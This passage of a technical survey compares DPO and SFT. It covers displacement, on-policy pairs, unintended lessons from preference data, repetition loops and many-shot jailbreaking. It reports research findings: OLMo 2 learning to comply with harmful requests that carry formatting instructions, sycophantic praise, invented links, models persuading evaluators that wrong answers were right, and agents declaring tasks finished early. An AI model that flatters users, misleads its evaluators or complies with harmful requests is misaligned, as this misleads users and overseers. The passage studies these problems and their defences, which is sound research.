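$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

Any movement away from the reference model therefore makes that model's typical answers less likely on average. If SFT has just trained the reference model on the chosen answers, they are typical answers too. The paper concluded that the chosen answers must therefore become less likely. That is too strong when they are better than the model's average answer, because their probability can rise while the average across the model's answers falls.

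### Pairs from the model's own answers

Squeezing is one reason to build pairs from the model's own answers. The model rarely assigns a very low probability to an answer it sampled, and rejecting that answer corrects a mistake the model actually makes. In their original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model. For datasets whose answers came from elsewhere, they first ran SFT on the chosen answers to bring the reference model closer to the data.

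Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a statistical reason as well. Coverage describes how well a model's sampled answers represent those of the ideal model that training aims at. Each answer has a vector of features, and $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of those features over the answers of model $\pi$. The coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

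$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi)$$

This means that the ideal model's answers vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampling model's in any direction. A smaller $C$ is better, and $C$ is never larger than the greatest ratio of the ideal model's probability for an answer to the sampling model's. If the ideal model gives an answer half the time and the sampling model gives it once in a hundred, the ratio for that answer is 50, and an annotator has to read about a hundred samples to see it once.

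If all the preference pairs come from the starting model, the number needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in the worst case like $C/\varepsilon^2$. On-policy DPO, which samples each new batch from the updated model, needs only about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants, that is roughly $5\,C$ pairs instead of $10{,}000\,C$. It needs fewer because training on the first batch improves the model, so the next batch contains answers closer to the ideal ones and is more informative.

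The proof assumes that answers' scores are linear in known features, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that each batch is large enough given the starting coverage. The batch size requirement is serious because a model can't receive feedback on answers it never samples. Kim and colleagues also design a sampling scheme, computed before training, that doesn't depend on coverage and needs only two rounds. Carefully chosen data can evidently make up for much of what a fixed dataset lacks.

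Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues' *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models released by Mistral AI, provides similar evidence. Its online DPO method samples two answers to each prompt from the current model and has a reward model compare them. The loss weights each answer by its estimated probability of winning, and any answer that falls into an endless loop automatically loses. The report found that this matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. However, the report gives no figures for the comparison, and the method includes several changes besides fresh sampling.

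Mistral also applied online DPO to its reasoning models after reinforcement learning. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then scored substantially higher on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model improved little on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

One option between fixed outside pairs and constant resampling is to sample pairs once from the model before preference training. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for a research agent, using about 21,000 pairs sampled from the agent's own SFT model. The pairs start close to what the model writes but become outdated as it changes.

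Training on pairs of the models' own answers can still do great harm, as it did with Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs. DPO on pairs written by various other models and labelled by people caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. A useful pair needs a rejected answer that the model could plausibly give and a chosen answer that differs from it in the way that matters.

### Reweighting what is already within reach

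Zhao and colleagues argue that offline preference training usually changes how often a model shows its existing behaviours, without adding new ones. The chosen and rejected answers mostly come from behaviour the model can already produce, and the loss only ranks them. The formula for the best policy seems to support this. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so an answer that starts with a probability of zero still has a probability of zero after training.

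But a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, and the multiplier can be very large. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that starts at one in a million would end at about 2%. The mathematics therefore sets no practical limit, and only results from real datasets can support the claim.

Zhao and colleagues allow an exception for chosen answers from a much stronger model, because these can contain solutions that the model being trained would rarely produce. Phi-2, a small model, gained more from outside pairs than from its own, which is consistent with this exception.

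Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, designed an experiment around the opposite concern. They wanted DPO to instil artificial traits, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. Some of these traits were absent from the starting model, so they planted them in the SFT data too. They reasoned that DPO almost certainly can't teach a behaviour the SFT model hardly ever shows without degrading the model more broadly. This was a design judgment, not a finding, but it shows that researchers rely on the reweighting view.

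### Whatever separates the two answers

A preference label records which answer the annotator chose, but not why. If chosen answers tend to be longer, friendlier or more confident, the loss falls when the model adopts those qualities, even if the annotators were judging something else.

DPO can turn a mild tendency into a very strong one. Suppose two answers differ only in length and annotators pick the longer one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4$. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

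$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{1/\beta}=4^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ the odds rise fourfold, so a model that began at even odds ends up choosing each answer as often as the annotators did. With $\beta=0.1$, a typical setting, they rise about a millionfold. In practice training stops long before the odds rise that far, but the objective still pushes the model toward always giving the answer people usually prefer.

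In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake over a correct one. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy. In 2024 Ryan Park and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss to stop answers from growing longer. That year Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF could make a model better at persuading human evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

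A preference-trained teacher model can pass these lessons on to its students. Mistral compared SFT teachers with and without preference training. Students of the preference-trained teacher were always substantially better, and they kept the advantage after their own preference training. The comparison measured only quality, so it doesn't show which accidental habits the students picked up.

### How OLMo 2 learned to comply

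What a model learns by accident can also affect its safety. The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo 2 models with their training data and copies saved after each training stage. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before and after DPO in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

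They found that DPO had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests when the request included a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The SFT model refused in all 100 attempts, with or without the word limit. The DPO model always refused without the limit but complied 95% of the time with it. Across 120 similar prompts from real conversations, the harmful response rate rose sharply, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

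To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the DPO model gave a harmful answer and the SFT model refused. They ran both answers through the SFT model, averaged its internal activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these differences is a vector $b$ that represents the change in behaviour. They treated every training pair in the same way, which gave

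$$d_i=a(y_i^+)-a(y_i^-)$$

where $a$ is the average activation over an answer. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between $d_i$ and $b$. A high value means that choosing $y_i^+$ over $y_i^-$ changes the activations in the same direction as the unwanted behaviour.

The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. To test whether they were responsible, the researchers changed the data and ran DPO again from the SFT model:

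| Change to the roughly 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap chosen and rejected | 78% |
| Delete all pairs with answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Retraining makes this much stronger evidence than the ranking alone. Ranking by a language model's toxicity scores or by a gradient-based method gave smaller reductions at this scale, although both did better when the researchers deleted only a few pairs. Swapping the labels slightly lowered mathematics scores. Deleting or swapping the highest-ranked pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

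Swapping worked better than deleting, much as replacing Gemini's answers about dates had worked better than removing the prompts. The 37% of harmful responses that remained after deletion may come from milder examples further down the ranking. Razin and colleagues' work suggests that pairs in which both answers are refusals could also be a source, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The labels came from GPT-4o, which used a rubric to score several language models' answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. A refusal ignores the requested tone and word limit, so a grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily score it below a harmful answer that follows them. This would explain why the behaviour depends on a formatting instruction, though the researchers didn't examine the grader's decisions directly.

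The case also complicates the claim that DPO only reweights. The SFT model never complied with the request about the competitor in 100 attempts, so compliance was new if we judge by samples. But adding $b$ to the SFT model's activations made it comply with requests of this kind when a formatting instruction was present, so the behaviour was already latent in the network and DPO made it common.

### Predicting the lessons before training

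Xiao and Aranguri's method starts from a known fault, whereas Bhalla and colleagues at the same company developed predictive data debugging to find faults before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through it and clustered related features. For each group of similar pairs, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in the chosen answers than in the rest of the dataset. This comparison removes general tendencies, such as chosen answers being longer throughout the dataset.

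They tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolci, Ai2's dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for the newer Olmo 3. Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes in concepts explained 90% of the variation in the changes that DPO produced ($R^2=0.9$). For concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, probably because many of these kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they show that the method can predict behaviour on familiar kinds of request, but not whether it can do so on new ones.

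The predictions led the researchers to several unintended lessons:

- The model used more bold text, tables, emoji and other formatting.
- It added more links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented.
- It praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, where the SFT model had answered neutrally.
- It readily wrote an odd kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

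The physics result shows that preference training increased flattery in one narrow area, an effect that a standard test would have missed. On general tests, the SFT model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, which changed its score only slightly. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, says that the researchers had expected a general increase.

DPO on Dolci also made models comply with more harmful requests, often when the requests were framed as fiction. Ai2 (2026) cited the finding as a reason to publish individual preference pairs and intermediate checkpoints, without which the researchers could only have guessed at the cause. The same training reduced refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent loss of safety may be a general shift towards compliance that developers partly want.

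Correcting these lessons proved harder than predicting them. The most successful method for refusals was reward shaping, which changes the reward $r$ to

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. With the sign reversed, the term strengthens a wanted concept. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and the models kept much of their gain in general ability.

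Lessons that depended on the prompt were harder to undo. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four of them: flattery about physics, invented links, the fan fiction and the recognition of test questions. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Correcting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because the model represents them in overlapping ways.

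DPO still increased that behaviour after the researchers filtered out the fan-fiction pairs that directly rewarded it. They then found a much larger set of similar stories in the SFT data. This is some of the better evidence for the reweighting view, since DPO seems to have amplified a behaviour that SFT had already taught.

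## Whether demonstrations can teach a model to stop repeating itself

Language models sometimes fall into a repetition loop, also called a doom loop, in which they repeat a span of text until they reach their length limit. Preference training can discourage this directly by using looping output as the rejected response in a pair. It is less clear whether demonstrations can help. SFT trains the model only on the prefixes in its data, and clean demonstrations, in which the unwanted pattern never occurs, contain no loops. By this argument, they can't teach the model to leave a loop once it has entered one.

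This argument would be a proof if the model had separate logits for every prefix. But a network shares parameters across prefixes, so training on clean demonstrations might still help it leave a loop. The premise that clean text contains no repetition is also slightly too strong. Song lyrics and tables repeat and then move on, and written-out reasoning often restates a fact before using it. Ordinary text therefore shows how to leave a repetition, but usually after two or three repeats rather than fifty.

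A more serious gap is that a model has to enter a loop before it needs to leave one. If a share $e$ of answers enter a loop and the model gets out of a share $x$ of those loops, the share of answers that stay stuck is

$$e\,(1-x)$$

Clean demonstrations can reduce $e$, the rate at which answers enter loops, even if they don't increase $x$, the rate at which the model leaves them. Suppose 10% of answers enter a loop and none leave. A developer could reduce the share of answers that stay stuck to 1.4% either by cutting entries to 1.4% of answers or by getting the model to leave 86% of its loops.

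### Three remedies

The argument applies to only one of the three kinds of training example that a developer might use:

| Training example | What the prefix contains | What training does at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstration | No loop | Raises the probability of the demonstrated text |
| Recovery demonstration | A loop already under way | Raises the probability of text that leaves the loop |
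| Pair that rejects the repetition | The text just before a repeat | Raises an alternative and lowers the repeat |

A demonstration of recovering from a loop is still a demonstration, and training on it uses the same SFT loss. So even if clean demonstrations didn't help against loops, that wouldn't mean demonstrations in general can't.

Recovery demonstrations also train against repetition fairly directly, because SFT lowers the logits of the alternatives to the demonstrated token. If the model gives the repeated token a probability of 0.9, one step of size 1 lowers its logit by 0.9. Once that probability has fallen to 0.05, the same step lowers the logit by only 0.05, while DPO on a preference pair keeps pushing the two options apart until the margin between them is large. In theory, then, both methods can make the first big correction, but DPO can reduce the repetition further.

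### Why loops sustain themselves

In 2026 the model developer Liquid AI described how a loop keeps itself going. According to Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, every repetition makes the next one more likely, and the probability of each token in the span climbs towards 1. Small differences near 1 matter a great deal, because the model has to reproduce every token of the span to complete another repeat. For a span of 20 tokens with fixed probabilities, the figures are:

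| Probability of each token | Chance of repeating the whole span | Average number of further repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 49 |

In a real loop the probabilities keep rising, so the model moves down the table as it goes.

Sampling settings can make this worse. Developers often run models at a low temperature $T$, which changes each token's probability $p(v)$ to

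$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. As $T$ approaches 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so it can't leave a loop in which every token is the most likely choice. Even a moderate temperature such as 0.67 prolongs the loop. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, that temperature raises 0.99 to about 0.999, which increases the expected number of further repeats roughly tenfold. Liquid AI found significant looping at 0.67.

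Mutual reinforcement explains why loops last, but not why they start. Liquid AI attributes the start to tokens that are likely in general, which a model falls back on when no other continuation stands out. In an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, loops most often started with " the" (11.4% of cases) and " So" (4.5%), followed by "Alternatively", "Wait" and " But". Most of these words are useful in reasoning, but they become a problem when the model uses them to restart the same line of thought.

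### Students that loop more than their teachers

The most direct evidence about what SFT does to looping comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

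Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. Harder problems usually caused more loops, and smaller models in the same family looped more often. A student model trained on a teacher's answers, a method called distillation, can also loop much more often than its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B.

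A student trained on answers from a teacher that rarely loops can therefore still loop often. The student's much smaller size probably explains some of the gap. But size can't fully explain looping, because a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the same number as QwQ, looped in 37% of its answers at low temperature.

Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning, since a student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher. In one case, they took the student's text from just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it, again always choosing the most likely token. The teacher avoided the loop and made substantial progress, so a useful next step was available and the student had given it too little probability.

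Their main explanation starts from a choice between a useful step that is hard to identify and an easy one that leads nowhere new, such as restating a known fact. Suppose the training text takes the easy step with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct one of $n$ possible useful steps. A student that can't tell which of the $n$ is correct minimises its loss by giving the easy step probability $p$ and each of the others

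$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on walks through a graph with five branches. In one version, the training walks made progress with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't identify the right branch gives each of the five a probability of 0.14, so returning to the start becomes its most likely action. If it always chooses the most likely action, it keeps returning to the start, even though the training walks usually made progress. The trained transformers looped heavily at low temperature on the harder graph.

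The argument from clean demonstrations doesn't easily explain this result, because the training walks weren't clean. Some returned to the start, sometimes more than once, before making progress. The students had been shown how to stop going back, but they couldn't learn which way to go instead. Demonstrations of recovery may fail for the same reason if the step that breaks the repetition is too hard for the student to predict.

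Pipis and colleagues also found that models loop even when nothing is hard to learn. When several steps are about equally good, small errors bias the student towards one of them, and the same errors recur at similar choices. In one AIME answer, the student repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Raising the temperature reduced looping in the open models, but the students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, so the added randomness mostly hides the learning errors rather than correcting them.

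The study doesn't compare each student with itself before distillation, so it doesn't show that clean demonstrations make looping worse. Pipis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated themselves more when their training text was more repetitive, and they found that several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little. Cleaner demonstrations probably do reduce how often a model loops, but small models still loop too often on hard problems.

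### From penalising repeats to choosing alternatives

Researchers were training models against repetition long before reasoning models appeared. In 2020 Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for each unwanted token $c$:

$$-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

One version penalises tokens that have already appeared in the text. Another has the model write continuations and penalises the sequences it repeats in them. A step on this loss lowers the logit of a penalised token $c$ in proportion to its current probability, so it has the most effect on repeats the model is likely to produce and almost none on those it would never write. DPO does nearly the opposite to rejected tokens, which causes squeezing.

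Unlikelihood training teaches a model which tokens to avoid, but not what to write instead. The Pairwise Cringe loss, which Jing Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on a preferred and a dispreferred answer together. It contrasts each unwanted token with one that the model ranks highly, and a soft margin shrinks the loss once the model finds the preferred answer much more likely than the other.

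Liquid AI's method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), narrows the comparison to a single position. It works in these steps:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at low temperature.
2. A detector finds spans that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
3. The method marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected.
4. It takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own most likely tokens at that position and marks them as chosen.
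5. Training raises the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to where it was.

Using many alternatives keeps the freed probability from all going to one other token. The developers also limit how often tokens that often cause repetition, such as "Wait", appear as the rejected token, because suppressing them too much damages the model's reasoning.

After this training, the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B looped on 1.4% of test prompts, down from 10.2%. In tests where the model always picked the most likely token, the rate for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model known for looping, fell from 22.9% to 1%. Scores on reasoning tests also rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the reduction in loops. This is plausible because the chosen tokens contain no new mathematics or programming.

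Liquid AI found that training for too long tended to damage the model and often created new loops, so it stops once the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in only 35% of the examples. Even when training stops at the right point, it can expose other tokens that start loops, so the developers sometimes repeat the whole procedure.

FTPO trains the model at the position just before the first repeat, where the prefix contains the span only once and looks like ordinary text. No loop exists yet, so FTPO teaches the model not to enter one, and the argument from clean demonstrations doesn't apply. Clean demonstrations still lack the model's own wording at this point, since the demonstrator wrote the prefix. A developer could supply that wording with SFT by training the model to write the chosen tokens at the same positions and leaving out the rejected ones. Liquid AI didn't test this, so its results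 show that FTPO works but not that the rejected tokens are necessary.

Other developers have adopted the method. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026), the report on six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, places FTPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Jais 3 builds on the K2 Horizon models, the smaller of which had already gone through a short FTPO stage to remove repetition. This suggests that developers still see a need for further training after a full SFT stage, although their choice of pipeline doesn't show which method works better.

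### Repaired text and preference pairs

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with both methods on the same material. They started from about 767,000 repetitive texts. A program found the repeated span in each text and removed everything after its first occurrence. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote a new continuation without seeing the removed text. After filtering, about 756,000 prompts had both a repetitive answer and a repaired one.

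The repaired answers fall between clean and recovery demonstrations. They contain the span once and then move on, so they show what to write at the position that FTPO targets. But the SFT loss covers the whole answer, including the opening that led to a loop. The repair was also imperfect, because the program kept the entire text when it found no periodic repetition, and the researchers didn't check the new continuations for repetition.

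They trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on the repaired answers and, separately, with DPO on pairs that preferred the repaired answer to the repetitive one. They also ran both methods in reverse, to increase repetition. The table shows the probability that each trained model gave to repetitive text, and the share of repeated three-character sequences in its own output:

| Training | Probability given to repetitive text | Repetition in own output |
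|---|---|---|
| SFT on repetitive answers | 0.968 | 0.723 |
| SFT on repaired answers | 0.920 | 0.372 |
| DPO preferring repetitive answers | 0.918 | 0.403 |
| DPO preferring repaired answers | 0.885 | 0.434 |
| SFT on repaired answers, then DPO preferring them | 0.596 | 0.565 |

On the models' own output, SFT on repaired answers did best, but its comparison with DPO isn't fair. SFT ran for 600 steps and DPO for 60, and SFT's learning rate was 20 times higher. Both runs used AdamW, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so SFT could move the model up to about 200 times as far. DPO seems to have barely changed the output. The model it trained to prefer repaired answers ended up slightly more repetitive than the one it trained to prefer repetition.

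The output measure is also unreliable for detecting loops. Ordinary English often reuses three-letter sequences, so a longer answer scores higher even if it never loops.

The other column fits the argument from clean demonstrations fairly well. After SFT on repaired answers, the model wrote the least repetitive text of the five, but it still assigned a high probability, 0.920, to repetitive text that the researchers gave it. That probability fell a long way only when DPO followed SFT and used the repetitive answers as rejected examples. SFT may have taught the model to avoid starting repetitions without teaching it to stop. But the same DPO stage raised repetition in the model's own output from 0.372 to 0.565, the opposite of what we would expect if it had taught the model to stop repeating itself.

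Wang and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside the model. They identified directions in its activations associated with repetition and measured how far training rotated them. SFT on repaired answers rotated them by about 26 degrees on average, and DPO by about 7. They concluded that SFT rewrites the internal structure behind a behaviour while DPO mostly reweights it. However, SFT and DPO also differed in training length and learning rate, which could produce the same pattern, so this is weak support for the reweighting view.

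Neither this study nor Liquid AI's settles whether SFT or preference training works better against repetition loops in text. A fair test would train models with each method on the same looping prefixes and the same continuations, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and count how often the models enter and leave loops.

### Agents that repeat their actions

The closest thing to such a test concerns agents, language models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools and reading the results. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that is repeated with the same arguments and returns the same result. In one example, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same location each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

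The training data come from the agent's own attempts. The repeated call is the rejected action, and the first later action that breaks the loop is the chosen one. The history just before the repeated call is the prompt for both, and DPO trains the agent on these pairs. The method needs no human judgments or correct answers, and 83% of the pairs come from failed attempts.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into interactive tasks. The agent had to summarise its history whenever it grew past 4,096 tokens. Each training method in the table used 8,000 examples:

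| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on runs with the full history available | 43.7% | 26.3% |
| SFT on runs that solved the task | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| SFT on the loop-breaking actions | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| DPO on the pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% |

All three kinds of SFT reduced looping, so demonstrations can help these agents. SFT on loop-breaking actions is close to training on demonstrations of recovery, since the history already contains the earlier call and often several repeats of it. It did only slightly better than SFT on successful runs, and with 300 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Adding the rejected action made a far bigger difference.

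The version of DPO with an added SFT term helps to explain why. The extra term raises the probability of the chosen action $y^+$, and with weight $\alpha$ it changes the balance between the two pushes:

$$\text{up on }y^+:\ \beta g+\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\qquad\qquad\text{down on }y^-:\ \beta g$$

Here $|y^+|$ is the length of the chosen action in tokens and $g$ is the usual DPO weight, which starts at 0.5. With $\beta=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and an action of 20 tokens, the upward push starts three times as strong as the downward one.

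Training with the SFT term raised the log-probability of the loop-breaking action by about 40, but it also raised that of the repeated call by about 12. Both are tool calls in the same format, so they are probably similar enough that training on one strengthens the other. Without the SFT term, the log-probability of the repeated call fell by 92 and that of the loop-breaking action fell by 7. This is likelihood displacement again, and it did the agent little harm here.

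DPO mainly taught the agent what not to do. Chen and colleagues placed the agent at 250 points where a loop had occurred and checked what it did next. After DPO, it repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, but it chose the recorded loop-breaking action no more often than before. Instead, it declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

The chosen actions still mattered. When the researchers kept the rejected actions but replaced each chosen action with a random one from the same history, 41.9% of runs looped. When they replaced it with the chosen action from another pair, 36.1% did. Rejecting the repeat while preferring an irrelevant alternative worked about as well as SFT on the right alternative, and both worked much less well than training on both actions in the original pair.

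An agent can also avoid loops by doing less. If it can't distinguish new actions from repeats, so that each action has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat, then limiting it to an average of $\varepsilon$ repeats per task limits its total number of actions $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}[W]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

Training shortened the runs from an average of 15.0 steps to 4.7, but part of the improvement remains when comparing runs of similar length. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share with a loop fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, which is a large reduction, though smaller than the overall figures suggest. With a higher learning rate, only 0.7% of runs looped, but the agent averaged just 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks. Larger models benefited more, with Qwen3-32B going from 37.7% of tasks solved to 44.8%.

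This comparison is limited evidence about SFT for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ for DPO on separate tasks, but describe no similar search for the SFT run. The learning rate matters a great deal here, since DPO at a quarter of the chosen rate still produced loops in 35.3% of runs. Second, the loop-breaking actions came from the agent's own mostly unsuccessful attempts. SFT trains the model to copy these actions, whereas DPO only requires them to be better than the repeated one. SFT on demonstrations from a more capable agent might have worked better.

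The result may also not apply to repetition loops in text, because agents seem to loop for a different reason. In text, each repeat makes the next more likely, whereas a record of a completed call makes the agent less likely to repeat it. The agent repeated its most recent call 3.3% of the time when the call and its result were left in the history, and 48.8% of the time when they were deleted. Many of its loops therefore happen because its summaries leave out calls it has already made. That isn't the only cause, since 29.0% of runs looped even with the full history available.

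The trained habit carried over to some other settings. After training on CodeGym pairs alone, the agent looped on 6.4% of questions in a web research test, down from 22.4%. Transfer in the other direction was weak. After training only on pairs from other environments, the agent looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, almost the same as with no training.

SFT could also undo what DPO had taught. In a separate evaluation, 6.5% of runs looped after DPO. Further SFT on successful CodeGym runs raised this to 29.7%, and another round of DPO brought it down to 2.3%.

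## Whether training can make a model break with earlier turns

A model in a repetition loop copies exact words. In a conversation, a model can also imitate its earlier replies more loosely, giving another reply of the same kind after many like it.

The cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prefix without any change to its parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model translates it without being told to. Users rely on this ability all the time, but it applies to tone as well as to tasks. If a conversation already contains forty replies in which the assistant insults the user, they are good evidence that the next reply will be insulting too. Training therefore has to make the model break with some patterns while still following others.

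### A delay or a cure

Researchers measure the pull of earlier replies by writing $n$ rude replies into a conversation and calculating the model's loss on one more. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to be rude. The loss falls roughly as a power law:

$$\text{loss}(n)\approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is the loss after a single rude example, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss falls with further examples. On logarithmic axes, loss against the number of examples is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, and $C$ sets its height.

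Suppose that the model becomes rude once the loss falls to some level $L$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the exponent $1/\alpha$ is 2, so doubling $C$ quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the same level. If $L=1$, a model with $C=4$ reaches it after 16 rude replies and a model with $C=8$ after 64. Training that raises $C$ makes the model look much better in short conversations, but a long enough conversation still brings the rudeness back. Lowering $\alpha$ has a much larger effect. With $C=4$, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.25 raises the number of replies needed from 16 to 256, and with $\alpha=0$ the earlier replies have no effect.

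Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of power law as many-shot jailbreaking, and that fine-tuning a model to resist unwanted patterns "merely delayed" them. Ackerman and Panickssery describe that result as a higher intercept with an unchanged slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), but their own experiment produced a different result.

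### Training on the reply that breaks the pattern

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through SFT and reinforcement learning, on about 4,000 examples. In some, the assistant insulted the user between 8 and 65 times and then gave a civil reply. In others, it repeatedly answered requests it should have refused and then refused one. The loss in both kinds covered only the final reply, so these were recovery demonstrations. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

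The effect on rudeness was large. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the next reply appropriate:

| Insulting replies already in the conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 58% | 98% |
| 48 | 4% | 100% |

The loss curve flattened too. On logarithmic axes, its slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.001. Even a slope as small as −0.013 can matter, because this loss is an average per token and small changes in it add up over a reply. If the average falls by 0.1, a 50-token reply becomes about 150 times ($e^5$) more likely.

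The insults in these tests were held-out examples from the training dataset. Ackerman and Panickssery also tested two sets of conversations from sources they hadn't trained on. The share of appropriate replies rose from 71% to 99% in one and from 79% to 96% in the other, and the slope became slightly positive. This is good evidence that the model didn't just memorise its training conversations. But both sets concerned requests that the model should refuse, which the training had covered. Nobody tested whether the model had become better at dropping a bad habit that the training hadn't covered.

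A model could also pass all these tests by ignoring all earlier examples, which would make it much less useful. To check this, the researchers showed it strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and gave no instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the task from the examples as well as the original did. Its scores on a standard conversation test barely changed (7.73 against 7.85), and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. In long ordinary conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, so the extra round of SFT had probably removed some of the style that Llama acquired in preference training.

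### Why the two results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their data. In half of their recovery examples, made-up labels replaced the model's usual speaker labels. Without these examples, they say, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible because a model that has seen only one format can learn to use that format as a cue.

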